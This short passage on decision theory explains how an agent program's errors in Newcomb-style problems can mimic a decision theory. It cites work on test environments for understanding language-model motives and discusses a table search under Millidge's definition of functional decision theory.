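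A program's mistake can also look like the use of a decision theory. A program that takes both boxes may be treating their contents as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, or it may have misread the predictor's accuracy. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* addresses a similar problem in language models, where many motives could often lead to the same action. It draws on more than 20 test environments and stresses ruling out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion. A researcher studying an agent program can first check that it responds correctly to the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in problems where all the theories agree.

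A researcher who tries all 16 tables in the four-environment suite carries out exactly the search by which Millidge defines functional decision theory. The winning table stores four answers and compares nothing. By his definition, then, the search follows functional decision theory, and the program it finds only records the result.
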